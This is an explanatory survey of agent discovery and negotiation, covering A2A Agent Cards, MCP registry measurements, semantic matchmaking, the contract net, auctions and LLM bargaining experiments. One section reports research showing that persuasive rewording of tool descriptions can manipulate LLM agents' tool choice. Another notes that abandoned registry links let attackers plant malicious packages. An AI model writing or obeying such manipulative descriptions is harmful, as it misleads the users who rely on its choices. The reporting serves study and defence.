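A2A has no shared registry that every agent must join. Each Agent Card sits on its owner's web domain, so the owner maintains only one copy, and the card disappears if the site does. The client must learn the domain from somewhere else. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) note that it may come from a curated registry or from a person who types it in.

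Public cards are still rare. The same researchers probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. In September 2026, the APIs.io page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers with cards, which together advertised 2,667 skills. APIs.io found more cards even though it looked only at providers in its own catalogue, so neither count is complete. Both also omit private cards inside companies. Several of the longest cards belong to services that charge other agents per call for data or small utilities.

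APIs.io also tested the 421 cards against version 1.0 of A2A, and only 258 (61%) passed. It concluded that the format is "fragmenting faster than it is spreading". Among the failures, 36 cards were still at an older address, where a current client would not look, and others used a list where the standard requires a different data structure.

However, the test seems partly out of date. APIs.io fails cards that contain a `supportedInterfaces` field, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list as mandatory in version 1.0. It also requires a `protocolVersion` field, which is missing from their list of the card's 14 fields. Some correct new cards have therefore probably failed, and some of the 258 may follow the older layout, so the true rate of conformance is unknown. Clients face at least two layouts, which a catalogue that specialises in such files has apparently confused.

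Cards have no expiry date either, so a client cannot tell how long a card's address will remain valid. *Beyond DNS* (2025) points out this problem and proposes a competing format in which stable addresses have a lifetime of one to six hours and frequently changing ones five to fifteen minutes, after which clients must fetch them again. Expiry times matter little for a hotel whose agent stays on one server for years, as the paper accepts.

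### The MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry works more like UDDI, since publishers submit entries to one public list. Each entry describes an MCP server and gives either a network address or the name of a downloadable package. The packages are stored elsewhere, for instance on npm, the main public store of JavaScript software. The registry is still a preview, and the Model Context Protocol project warns that its data may be reset and guarantees neither uptime nor durability. The project expects other directories, which it calls aggregators, to copy the entries about once an hour and add services such as user ratings and security scans.

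The MCP registry has grown far beyond UDDI's size. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. To find out how many worked, Afsar drew 400 entries at random from the active servers that users download from npm and run on their own machines. A test program tried to start each server once, without passwords or repairs.

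- 195 servers (48.8%) started and completed the opening exchange of the protocol.
- 150 (37.5%) never got that far.
- 53 (13.3%) needed credentials.
- 2 (0.5%) pointed to packages that no longer existed.

Almost every link worked because npm keeps the packages, but more than a third of the linked programs did not start. A few might have started on a second attempt. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers, 66.7% started, so surveys that examine only popular servers overstate how many servers work.

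Most of the repeated descriptions in the MCP registry come from multiple versions of the same server, because the registry returns a separate record for each version. In *MCP Registry Census*, Sinha (2026) found 84,241 records for 25,423 servers on 28 August 2026. Of those records, 74.6% repeat another's description, but the share falls to 3.6% when each server is counted once. Sinha also found 394 servers that gave no way to reach them and 268 deprecated servers that were still listed. Afsar compared the tools of the working servers and found no near-identical descriptions from different servers. Copies may still exist, because a publisher can reuse someone else's code and reword the description.

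*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from several marketplaces and judged 49.1% of them valid. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 1,379 dead links in four registries, with the share reaching 6.84% in one of them. In 212 cases, anyone could have re-registered the abandoned GitHub account and put malicious software at an address that the registry still listed. Dead MCP entries can therefore let attackers take over trusted names, which is a more serious problem than the wasted time that dead UDDI entries caused clients.

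Remote servers are harder to count. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried 179 addresses, and 42.5% accepted a connection within five seconds. Most of the addresses came from Smithery, a commercial directory. Only 29 came from the official registry, where Afsar later counted more than 12,000 remote servers, so the result is weak evidence about that registry. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used internet scans and other public sources in July 2026 and confirmed about 640 active servers. Afsar reports that the same study found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days between measurements.

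These percentages come from tests of very different strictness:

| Study | Entries tested | What counted as a pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Rosu | About 1,200 UDDI entries | The description could be downloaded | About 33% |
| Al-Masri and Mahmoud | 1,405 UDDI entries | The description was also valid | 17% |
| *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | Links in four MCP registries | The link still worked | 93.2% to 99.9% |
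| Afsar | 400 MCP Registry entries | The program started and answered | 48.8% |

The MCP registries do well on whether their links lead anywhere, a test that UDDI mostly failed. Afsar's test is closer to what a client needs. The most comparable figure for UDDI comes from Kim and Rosu, who reached a live service from about a quarter of entries.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

The Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD) combines central search with descriptions of tools and agents kept on their owners' sites. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) published version 0.91 of the *ARD Specification* as a proposal on 26 August 2026. They note that users or developers of current LLM agents usually have to install each tool or agent by hand, and that the LLM then chooses among them by reading all their descriptions. Thousands of descriptions would not fit into the text that a model can process at once.

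Under ARD, the traveller's agent would send a search service a query such as "book a hotel room in New York". The service would return a short list, and the LLM would read only that list. The hotel describes its agent once, on its own domain, and any search service can index the description. Search services can rank results using information that a card does not contain, such as who published it and how much others use it. ARD covers both MCP servers and A2A agents, and search services can connect with one another. A draft from the AgentFinder Project, with very similar wording, requires every registry to offer search over ordinary web requests, whatever other protocols it supports.

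ARD's linked search services resemble FIPA's linked directories, and version 0.91 expresses its entries in JSON-LD, a format from the Semantic Web. Agents had to register with FIPA's directories, whereas an ARD search service can collect descriptions from the web as Google collects pages. ARD is too new for anyone to know whether it will give better results than the MCP Registry.

### Do centralised directories always fail?

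Petrova and colleagues class the Directory Facilitator and UDDI as centralised registries and argue that centralised discovery fails at web scale. They see Agent Cards as a step towards a decentralised alternative. The two older systems are poor evidence that centralised discovery fails at web scale, because neither came close to that size. UDDI listed about 1,200 services and Agentcities 41 platforms, few enough for one ordinary computer to store. UDDI's operators also kept synchronised copies of the registry, so it did not depend on a single machine. The MCP Registry already lists about twenty times as many servers as UDDI listed services.

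Search engines are the clearest counterexample. Google alone controls its index, which covers a large part of the web. It does not wait for owners to register, and it has a reason to remove dead links because it earns advertising money only if people find its results useful. Search engines were less good at describing what they found. Al-Masri and Mahmoud noted that many of the service files had no description of what the service did, and that methods designed for web pages could return irrelevant services.

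Package registries succeed for another reason. npm stores the software as well as the listing, so links rarely break, although the program may not run. Apple also reviews each app before it goes on sale in its App Store, and its commission on many purchases pays for the reviews. Al-Masri and Mahmoud report that Salesforce and other companies avoided UDDI because of its limitations and built their own service portals, such as Salesforce's AppExchange. But control by one operator does not guarantee success. Three independent portals for web services, BindingPoint, Woogle and SalCentral, had closed by the time of Al-Masri and Mahmoud's study.

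Even Agent Cards depend on a directory with a single root, the domain name system, which translates names such as hotel.example into network addresses. It has worked at web scale for decades. Each owner manages the records for its own domain and pays a yearly fee. A name eventually lapses if nobody pays for it, which removes abandoned entries like those that nobody cleared from UDDI.

The failed directories were alike less in their central structure than in relying on voluntary registration, with nobody paid to maintain the entries. This neglect may explain why they failed, but so may low demand, and the two are hard to separate. If thousands of clients had searched UDDI every day, its operators would have had a reason to clean it and companies a reason to correct their entries. The programming examples and contest entries in Kim and Rosu's data suggest that the registry contained few services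 worth finding.

The 2006 Microsoft post predicted that public UDDI registries would return as paid services whose operators guaranteed the quality of the listings. The MCP Registry has a similar arrangement, in which it provides a free basic list and aggregators add ratings and scans. Commercial operation has not yet produced reliable listings, though. Fewer than half of the 179 remote addresses accepted a connection, and most of the 179 came from Smithery's directory.

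## Semantic service discovery: matching requests to offers by meaning

If a directory searches by matching text, a traveller who looks for "car hire" in New York will miss a firm that registered the same service as "vehicle rental", because the two phrases share no word. The UDDI directory had this weakness. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* that its keyword search looked only at names, and that a client could not even express a request for a service that sells cars.

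Semantic Web researchers proposed describing both requests and offers with concepts from shared ontologies. A program called a matchmaker could then infer that hiring a car is one way of renting a vehicle, and return a ranked list of providers. The traveller's agent would contact those providers directly.

### Describing a service in OWL-S and WSMO

The best-known language for such descriptions was OWL-S, originally called DAML-S. Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004), in *OWL-S*, divide a description into three parts. The profile advertises what the service does, the process model sets out how a client interacts with it, and the grounding gives the message formats and network details. Most matchmakers read only the profile, which describes a service through four kinds of statement. For a car rental firm they might be:

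- **Inputs**, the information the service needs: a pick-up city, dates and a card number.
- **Outputs**, the information it returns: a booking confirmation.
- **Preconditions**, which must already be true: the card is valid and the driver has a licence.
- **Effects**, the changes in the world: the firm charges the card and reserves a car.

Preconditions and effects were awkward to write because OWL, the underlying ontology language, describes classes and relations but cannot express the logical formulas they require. Providers had to write these formulas in a separate logic language and embed them as blocks of text, which ordinary Semantic Web software skipped.

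OWL-S also allowed a service's profile to contradict its process model. Martin and colleagues imagine a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but follows a bookseller's process. Clients would select it to book trips, and it would ask them for book titles and ISBNs. A profile could include a quality rating, but the client had to verify it.

In OWL-S, a request takes the same form as an advert, because the client describes an imaginary service that would meet its needs. In the Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO), which de Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues (2005) submitted to the web standards body W3C, the client instead states a goal from its own point of view. The WSMO Working Group (2005) notes in its slides that there may be no service that can satisfy this goal. The client and the provider can use different ontologies, because components called mediators translate between them.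 A mediator could link the traveller's "car hire" to the firm's "vehicle rental". Mediators spare everyone from having to adopt one vocabulary, but somebody still has to write them.

W3C's *Team Comment on Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO) Submission* (2005) asked for more background, such as real use cases, to explain which problems the framework was meant to solve.

### One request against four adverts

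Paolucci and colleagues built a matchmaker for DAML-S profiles and connected it to a UDDI registry on IBM's test site. The matchmaker compares a request with every advert.

1. For each output in the request, it finds the advertised output that matches best. If any requested output has no match, it rejects the advert.
2. It gives the advert the degree of its worst-matched output.
3. It repeats the comparison for inputs in the opposite direction, so every input that the advert needs must match something that the request supplies.
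4. It sorts the adverts by their outputs and uses the inputs only to break ties.

The degree of a match depends on where the two concepts stand in the ontology. One concept subsumes another if it covers everything that the other covers, as "vehicle" subsumes "car". From best to worst, the degrees are:

- **Exact**: the two concepts are the same, or the requested concept is a direct subclass of the advertised one.
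- **Plug-in**: the advertised concept subsumes the requested one from further up the hierarchy.
- **Subsumes**: the requested concept subsumes the advertised one.
- **Fail**: neither concept subsumes the other.

The paper's ontology places Bus and Car under Vehicle, and Sedan, Station Wagon and SUV under Car. The example below adds Electric Sedan under Sedan so that one request produces all four degrees. The traveller's agent requests a Sedan and supplies a city and dates. Four firms need exactly those inputs but advertise different outputs.

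| Advertised output | Position in the ontology | Degree | What the traveller can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Directly above Sedan | Exact | A sedan, if the firm offers every direct type of car |
| Vehicle | Two levels above Sedan | Plug-in | Some kind of vehicle, perhaps a sedan |
| Electric Sedan | Directly below Sedan | Subsumes | A sedan, but only an electric one |
| Bus | On another branch | Fail | No sedan |

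The exact match with Car assumes that firms advertise honestly, because the matchmaker can't check whether a firm that advertises Car has any sedans. Paolucci and colleagues reason that advertising Car commits a firm to providing every immediate subtype of car, and that a firm with only station wagons would do better to say so.

The degree of match also depends on how finely the ontology divides its concepts. If its author inserted Family Car between Car and Sedan, the advert for Car would drop from exact to plug-in, even though the firm's service had not changed.

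A dishonest firm could exploit the plug-in rule by advertising Thing, the top concept in the ontology. Thing subsumes everything, so the firm would be a plug-in match for the sedan. Paolucci and colleagues foresaw adverts from a "provider of everything" and relied on the ranking to place them below more precise ones. In this example, the dishonest firm would rank below the firm that advertised Car, but above the one that advertised Electric Sedan and really has electric sedans.

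OWLS-MX, a matchmaker that Klusch, Fries and Sycara describe in *OWLS-MX*, ranks the same relationships differently. It places outputs that are more specific than the request above more general ones, so it would put Electric Sedan first, as a plug-in match under its own definition of that term, and Car second. Like Bus, Vehicle would fail the logical test, because OWLS-MX accepts a more general output only if it is one level above the request. Two clients using the same ontology but different matchmakers could therefore receive opposite rankings.

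### Adding text similarity to logic

Klusch and colleagues tested whether logic alone was enough to match requests to services. Version 2.2 of their test collection, OWLS-TC, had more than 1,000 service descriptions from fields such as travel, medical care and weaponry. Most came from IBM's public UDDI registries, and the researchers converted them to OWL-S with partly automatic tools. The collection also had 28 requests, and about a dozen people picked out 10 to 20 relevant services for each request.

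The experiment measured precision, the share of returned services that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant services that the matchmaker returns. For the 20 top-ranked services, the results were:

| Version of OWLS-MX | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Logic and text similarity | 0.74 | 0.557 |

In one example where text similarity helped, a client wants to know which hospital physician treated a patient, and a service returns the emergency physician who treated the patient before the journey to hospital. The two concepts are siblings in the ontology, so neither subsumes the other and the logical test fails. But their definitions share words such as "physician" and "person", and this overlap was enough for the combined version to return the service.

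Logic-based matching could also produce absurd results. It rated a dating service as exactly equivalent to a request to buy a book because the profiles left out some inputs or outputs. A rule that every listed item must have a match is automatically satisfied when the list is empty.

Matching by text similarity produced different errors. In another example, a client wanted a service that could either colour or frame a picture, but one service could only do both. The text comparison discarded "and" and "or" as unimportant words, so it scored the request and the service as identical.

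The combined version did not beat text similarity alone, but a revised version, OWLS-MX2, did slightly. Klusch and colleagues explain that most ontologies contained little more than simple class hierarchies, so logical matching could draw on few fine distinctions.

The text comparison used the formal definitions of the concepts, so "surgeon" expanded to include "hospital physician", "physician" and "person". Somebody had to build the ontology and annotate the services before the program had those words to compare. The result therefore does not show that plain descriptions would have worked as well as annotated ones.

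### The S3 contest

Researchers from several institutions set up an annual contest on semantic service selection, S3, to compare matchmakers on the same data. Klusch reports in *The S3 Contest* that the OWLS-TC test collection grew from 500 services and four human judges to 1,083 services, 42 requests and more than a dozen judges. A service counted as relevant if at least one judge considered it so, and unrated services counted as irrelevant.

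The table shows selected results for OWL-S services from *5th International Semantic Service Selection Contest* (Klusch, König-Ries and colleagues, 2013), which reports the 2012 edition. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant services appear near the top of the list. The first score treats each service as relevant or not, and the second also accounts for how relevant it is.

| Matchmaker | Method | Yes-or-no relevance | Graded relevance |
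|---|---|---|---|
| iSeM 1.1 | Logic, text and ontology structure, with learned weights | 0.922 | 0.841 |
| SeMa2 | Logic, text and structure, with fixed weights | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| iSeM-TSM1 | Text and ontology structure, without logic | 0.861 | 0.916 |
| EMMA | A logical filter, then a combined matchmaker | 0.762 | 0.870 |
| OWLS-iMatcher | Text only | 0.672 | 0.719 |
| SPARQLent | Logic only | 0.612 | 0.728 |

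Matchmakers that combined methods again did better than those that used only logic, and a matchmaker could perform well without any logical reasoning. The ranking of the top matchmakers is less certain. iSeM won by the first measure but came seventh of ten by the second, and it had learned its weights from 5% of the test collection. The German research centre DFKI, which developed iSeM, had also created the collection and coordinated the contest.

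Few entrants used preconditions and effects, although these can determine whether a service matches a request. For example, a client may want a service to open a closed door. A service that opens doors and one that closes them both take a door as input and return no information, so only their preconditions and effects distinguish them. Just 15% of the services in the collection stated any preconditions or effects, and using them raised precision only a little.

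The contest tested whether programs could find relevant service descriptions in a collection that researchers had assembled, but not whether the descriptions were true or the services worked.

### Who would pay for annotation?

Matchmakers had very few public service descriptions to search outside the test collections. In *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing looked for public descriptions in four semantic formats during 2007 and early 2008, using Google, other search engines, and their own crawler, which explored 11.2 million links. They found 1,439 descriptions, only 65 of them outside test collections. They acknowledged that companies and research projects might keep others private, but had no evidence of how many.

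A provider had to annotate its service before it could benefit. A car rental firm would need to choose an ontology, annotate every input and output, and update the annotations whenever its service changed. It would gain customers only if their agents used matchmakers, and developers had little reason to build such agents for 65 services. Public research money paid for tools and test data. The German research ministry funded the S3 contest and, with the European Commission and the US defence research agency DARPA, supported OWLS-MX. But this funding gave rental firms no continuing reason to maintain their descriptions.

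To make annotation easier, Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Web Service Semantics* adding ontology references to WSDL, the description format that web service developers already used. W3C standardised a similar format, SAWSDL, in 2007. This simpler approach did not bring many real services either. Klusch reports that most entries in the SAWSDL test collection were converted from the OWL-S collection, and only 2% came directly from the web or from contributors. Lack of demand was probably an obstacle, as well as the effort of writing annotations.

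Some of WSMO's designers had doubts about using rich descriptions on the open web. In *Web Service Discovery* (Bachlechner, Lausen and colleagues, 2006), WSMO designers Holger Lausen and Dieter Fensel and their colleagues compared ways of finding public services and found that Google had the best coverage. For the near future, they favoured simple text search, followed by standard vocabularies. They saw rich formal frameworks as better suited to "semi closed environments" such as networks shared by business partners. Two systems for emergency medical assistance did use OWLS-MX.

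Meanwhile, web developers moved to simpler interfaces. *Investigating Web APIs on the World Wide Web* (Maleshkova, Pedrinaci and Domingue, 2010) found that web APIs increasingly dominated, and that their owners commonly documented them on ordinary web pages instead of in a formal language such as WSDL. A programmer had to read the page and write code for each API, and existing tools for automatic discovery could hardly be reused. But a web page was immediately useful to the API's owner, because programmers could read it without special software.

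Schema.org, the shared vocabulary that did spread widely, offered websites more benefit for much less work than OWL-S. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011, and search engines can use its labels to display a price or a rating beside a result, so a hotel has a reason to add them even if no agent ever visits. The hotel can label its name, address and price without writing logical preconditions or effects.

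### How LLM agents choose tools

LLMs can read the plain-language documentation that earlier matchmakers could not use. In the simplest arrangement, as in the MCP weather example, the model receives the descriptions of all available tools with the user's request and picks one. The model can match "car hire" with "vehicle rental" without a shared ontology.

The provider only has to write a few sentences, which it may already have written for human programmers. It can state preconditions in ordinary language. If it writes that drivers must be at least 25, an LLM given the traveller's age can rule the service out for a younger traveller, without either side adopting an ontology that includes minimum age.

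This arrangement becomes less reliable as the list of tools grows, because the model has to pick the right description from many irrelevant or similar ones. A common remedy is to search the descriptions first and give the LLM only the few closest to the request. The search program converts the request and each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings can match "car hire" with "vehicle rental", which the text comparison in OWLS-MX could not do because it needed shared words.

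In *RAG-MCP* (2025), Gan and Sun compared giving a model the descriptions of all the tools offered through MCP with first using a search to narrow them down. The model chose the correct tool in 13.62% of cases with all the descriptions and in 43.13% with the search. The search also cut the length of the prompts by more than half.

Anthropic reported a similar benefit in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). In its tests with large sets of tools, a search tool raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and the newer Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model did better without the search tool than the older one with it, so better models also reduce the problem. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

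If a search step leaves the right tool off its short list, even a perfect LLM cannot choose it. A longer list is more likely to include the right tool but leaves the LLM with more wrong ones to reject. Developers therefore still have to balance precision against recall, as the designers of the earlier matchmakers did.

### Winning selection by rewording

Because LLMs are sensitive to wording, providers can also gain business by rewriting their descriptions instead of improving their services. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih and colleagues (2025) edited tool descriptions and made the edited versions compete with the originals. Some edits added assertive claims, for example that the tool was the most effective one for its purpose. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with a suitably edited description more than ten times as often as the same tool with its original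 description. The effects varied across the 17 models in the study, so a provider could not rely on one wording to work with every model.

In car hire, this would let a firm with an ordinary fleet attract more bookings by calling itself the best choice for every trip. The matchmaker of Paolucci and colleagues would have ignored such praise because it compared only the concepts for inputs and outputs. A firm could get a false match by claiming a concept that did not fit its service, such as Thing, but not by adding adjectives. With natural-language selection, firms can still lie about what a service does, and they can also use persuasive wording to get chosen.

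Developers could limit persuasion by having a program reduce each description to its factual claims before the LLM chooses. That would remove "the best choice for every trip" but leave a false claim that the firm has sedans in New York. Formal descriptions had the same weakness, since an OWL-S profile could also state that a firm rented cars it did not have.

To detect such a lie, the traveller's agent needs evidence from a source other than the firm, such as records of earlier bookings. ARD's search services could factor in how much others use a tool, but usage is weak evidence if agents chose the tool for the wording of its description. A firm that gained bookings through a persuasive description would then rise in the rankings and gain more bookings.

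## The contract net and automated negotiation

Once a traveller's agent has found several hotels, it must choose one and settle the terms. The contract net, in which contractors bid for a manager's task, makes the hotels compete. Its inventor designed it for cooperating computers. Later researchers had to work out what changes when the bidders belong to rival companies.

### Smith's protocol, step by step

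*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for a network of computers, called nodes, to share out work without a central scheduler. Any node can be a manager or a contractor, and a contractor can split its task and contract out the parts to other nodes.

His example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, while others can process data but have no sensors. Node 25, a processing node, needs data.

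1. Node 25 broadcasts an announcement. It gives the type of task and the node's position, and it states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Each node that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible. Here it must have a sensor and be in area A. Other nodes stay silent, which saves messages.
3. Eligible nodes may receive announcements from several managers. Each prefers the nearest one, because communication is easier, and bids just before that manager's deadline. Node 42 sends node 25 its position and a list of its three sensors.
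4. Node 25 chooses a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract that names two of the three sensors.
5. Node 42 reports its results, either in stages or all at once. If it breaks down, node 25 can announce the task again.

A bid describes what the node can do but includes no price, and the manager takes the description as true. Smith could assume this because his nodes cooperated on one shared problem, so node 42 had nothing to gain by claiming a sensor it didn't have. A manager that receives no bids can also ask why. Nodes can answer that they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks, and the manager can then wait or relax its conditions. This feature also assumes cooperation, since a hotel, for example, would often prefer to keep such information from a customer.

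### The FIPA version

FIPA made the contract net one of its standard conversation patterns, using the performatives of its message language. In the hotel booking, it would run as follows.

1. The traveller's agent sends each hotel a `cfp`, or call for proposals, that describes the room and sets a deadline.
2. Each hotel's agent answers with `propose` and its terms, or with `refuse`.
3. After the deadline, the traveller's agent sends `accept-proposal` to the hotel it has chosen and `reject-proposal` to the others. It may also reject them all.
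4. The chosen hotel's agent sends an `inform` message when it has done the job, or `failure` if it could not.

FIPA added the rejection message. Smith had considered telling losing bidders the outcome, but expected this to increase traffic greatly. FIPA also specified an iterated version, in which the traveller's agent can ask for improved offers over several rounds.

The standard describes proposals as binding, but FIPA's formal definition of `propose` covers only what the sender will intend to do if the other side accepts. The definition of `agree` has the same weakness. Neither Smith nor FIPA explained how a hotel should decide what to offer.

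### TRACONET: bidding what a job would add

Sandholm (1993) proposed a rule for agents that pursue their own interests. In his system, TRACONET, each agent represented a haulage company's dispatch centre, with its own vehicles and deliveries. The centres' territories overlapped, so one company's lorry might pass close to another company's customer.

A centre bids its marginal cost, which is the amount that a new delivery would add to its total:

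c(T ∪ {t}) − c(T)

Here T is the set of deliveries the centre already has, t is the new one, and c is the cost of the cheapest routes that cover a set. If a centre's routes cost 400 and would cost 430 with the extra delivery, it bids 30. The centre that wants to hand over the delivery calculates how much it would save by removing it. If that is 80, any price between 30 and 80 leaves both companies better off, and neither has to reveal its routes. Finding the cheapest routes takes far too long for large sets of deliveries, so TRACONET's agents used quick estimates.

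Sandholm tested the system on a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five centres around Finland, three belonging to one company and two to another. Each agent ran on its own workstation, planned its own routes and then traded deliveries with the others. The trades reduced transport costs considerably. But Sandholm had written all five agents, and their starting routes came from a simple planning program, so the test does not measure how much the companies would have saved compared with their own dispatchers' plans.

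### When one job changes the cost of another

Marginal-cost bidding can still give work to the wrong company. Suppose a customer has two jobs, and two hauliers have these costs:

| | Either job alone | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Haulier A | 70 | 90 |
| Haulier B | 60 | 120 |

The customer announces the first job, and B wins it by bidding 60 against A's 70. For the second job, A bids 70 again. B's marginal cost is 120 − 60 = 60, so it bids 60 and wins again. The customer pays 120, although A would have done both jobs for 90. A saves money only if it gets both jobs, perhaps because they are in the same town, but it never has a chance to bid on them together.

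Trading the jobs afterwards does not help if the hauliers trade one job at a time. B would save 60 by giving up a job, but A would charge 70 to take it. Sandholm called such a situation 1-optimal, because no exchange of a single job can improve it. An exchange of two jobs would improve it, so it is not 2-optimal.

A could gamble by bidding 45 for the first job. It would break even if it also won the second at 45, but it would lose 25 if it won only one.

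The problem disappears if the customer announces both jobs as a bundle. A bids 90, B bids 120, and A wins. Some versions of TRACONET formed bundles by a rule of thumb, such as pairing a delivery with its neighbour on the route if removing both would save much more than removing one. A more general method is a combinatorial auction, in which hauliers bid on any bundles they choose and a program selects the cheapest set of bids that covers every job.

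This flexibility requires a lot of computation. Two jobs form three possible bundles, ten jobs form 1,023, and thirty form more than a billion. A haulier has to solve a routing problem to price each bundle it cares about. The auctioneer then has to choose among overlapping bids. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, auctioneers limit the permitted bundles or use programs that usually find a good answer in reasonable time.

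Companies have nevertheless used such auctions. In 1993, Sears Logistics Services let trucking firms bid on packages of routes and saved 13% compared with its earlier purchasing methods, as the economist John Ledyard and colleagues later reported. Sears changed its whole way of buying, so bundling may not account for all of the saving. Other kinds of auction also became common. Governments use them to sell radio spectrum, and Google runs one whenever it sells advertising space beside search results. In each case, one organisation runs the auction and enforces its rules, as the electronic institutions that ran auctions did.

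### Bids that are still open

A haulier often has to bid on one job before it knows whether it has won another. Suppose haulier A is waiting for the result of its bid on one job when the customer announces a second. The second job will cost A 20 if it wins the first, and 70 if it does not. A bid of 70 would cover A's costs either way but will probably lose. If A bids 20 and wins only the second job, it will lose 50.

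TRACONET's agents normally assumed that none of their open bids would succeed. This assumption made the calculation fast but was sometimes wrong, and because bids were binding, an agent occasionally had to accept a delivery at a loss. Sandholm compared this approach with one that allowed each agent only one open bid and one open announcement at a time. Costs fell faster per round of negotiation when agents could have several bids open, but they sometimes rose again. They never rose under the stricter limit, though they took more rounds to fall.

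Smith had faced the same choice. His nodes could have several open bids, and a node that won more than one contract queued them, which could delay urgent work. Letting nodes refuse an award would have prevented the queue but would have required at least one more message per contract.

In the mid-1990s, Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a compromise called levelled commitment, in which either side can withdraw from a contract by paying a penalty set in advance. Suppose a hotel has promised a room for $200, with a penalty of $30, and then receives an offer of $260. It can pay the penalty and still be $30 better off, while the traveller has $30 towards another room. Sandholm and Lesser recognised that if the traveller also wants to cancel, each side may exploit the rule by holding out until the other withdraws and pays. They showed that both sides can still do better under such contracts than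 under contracts that don't allow withdrawal.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that an LLM agent typically exists for a single task, so penalizing the agent itself has no effect. The penalty would have to fall on the owner, through a deposit or a payment account that outlasts the agent.

### False bids and second-price auctions

TRACONET's tests assumed that agents reported their costs honestly, although its pricing rule rewarded them for exaggerating. The two sides split the gain, so the price was halfway between the buyer's stated maximum and the bid. In the earlier example, a maximum of 80 and a bid of 30 give a price of 55. If the bidder claims a cost of 70, the price rises to 75. The bidder risks losing to a rival, but if it has no close rival, it has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

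In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a remedy now known as the second-price auction. When hauliers compete for a job, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. In the example, B bids its true cost of 60 and A bids its true cost of 70, so B wins and receives 70. B would gain nothing by bidding 65, because it would still receive 70. If it bid 75, it would lose a job that would have earned it 10. A could win by bidding 55, but it would receive only 60 for a job that costs it 70. Each haulier therefore does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the other bids.

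The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to bundles. A would win both jobs and receive 120, the cost of the best alternative without A. The customer pays 30 more than the work costs A, but this payment rule gives A no reason to lie. The guarantee requires the auctioneer to find the cheapest allocation. If the auctioneer uses a quick approximation because the exact problem is too hard, bidders may again gain by lying.

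Second-price rules also do not stop hauliers from secretly agreeing to bid high, or an auctioneer from inventing a second bid. A haulier can also bid its true cost and then deliver late. Customers can reduce the risk of late delivery by rating hauliers on their past conduct.

### How many messages a contract takes

If a traveller's agent sends a FIPA call for proposals to 100 hotels and all of them make an offer, the parties exchange 301 messages: 100 calls, 100 proposals, 100 acceptances or rejections, and one final report. Smith's contract net had several ways to reduce this kind of traffic. Eligibility conditions kept unsuitable nodes from bidding, and a manager that knew the right contractor could award it the task directly. In a busy network, idle nodes could advertise themselves instead of waiting for announcements.

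TRACONET's agents became overloaded even though they sent announcements only to centres whose territory contained the destination. Each open bid slowed the feasibility check for the next one, while new announcements kept arriving. Sandholm solved the problem by having agents ignore old announcements.

With LLM agents, the size of the messages matters much less than the work of processing them. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) reports that attaching a contract to a task message made it 54% larger, from 972 to 1,497 bytes. The time needed to send the extra bytes is trivial compared with the half a second to five seconds an LLM takes to respond. But if 100 hotels' agents each use an LLM to prepare an offer for the same booking, 99 of those offers go unused. Ordinary code that takes little compute could check dates and room types first, which would do the same job as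 Smith's eligibility conditions.

### What LLM agents pay and charge

LLM agents can bargain without a fixed protocol. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025, in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

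Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without real exchanges. In two of the four versions, some people's agents ran on the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the agents would fare against hostile strangers.

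When Anthropic's volunteers told their agents to bargain aggressively, it made no significant difference to prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which instructions mattered more. In it, 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini, and the agents carried out about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Agents with warm, friendly prompts reached agreement more often but got less from each agreement, while agents with dominant prompts got more when they reached a deal. The agent with the best all-round prompt had instructions to prepare carefully before bargaining, and it reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. The results may differ from Anthropic's because the competition's participants had days to test and refine their prompts, whereas Anthropic's volunteers gave brief instructions in an interview.

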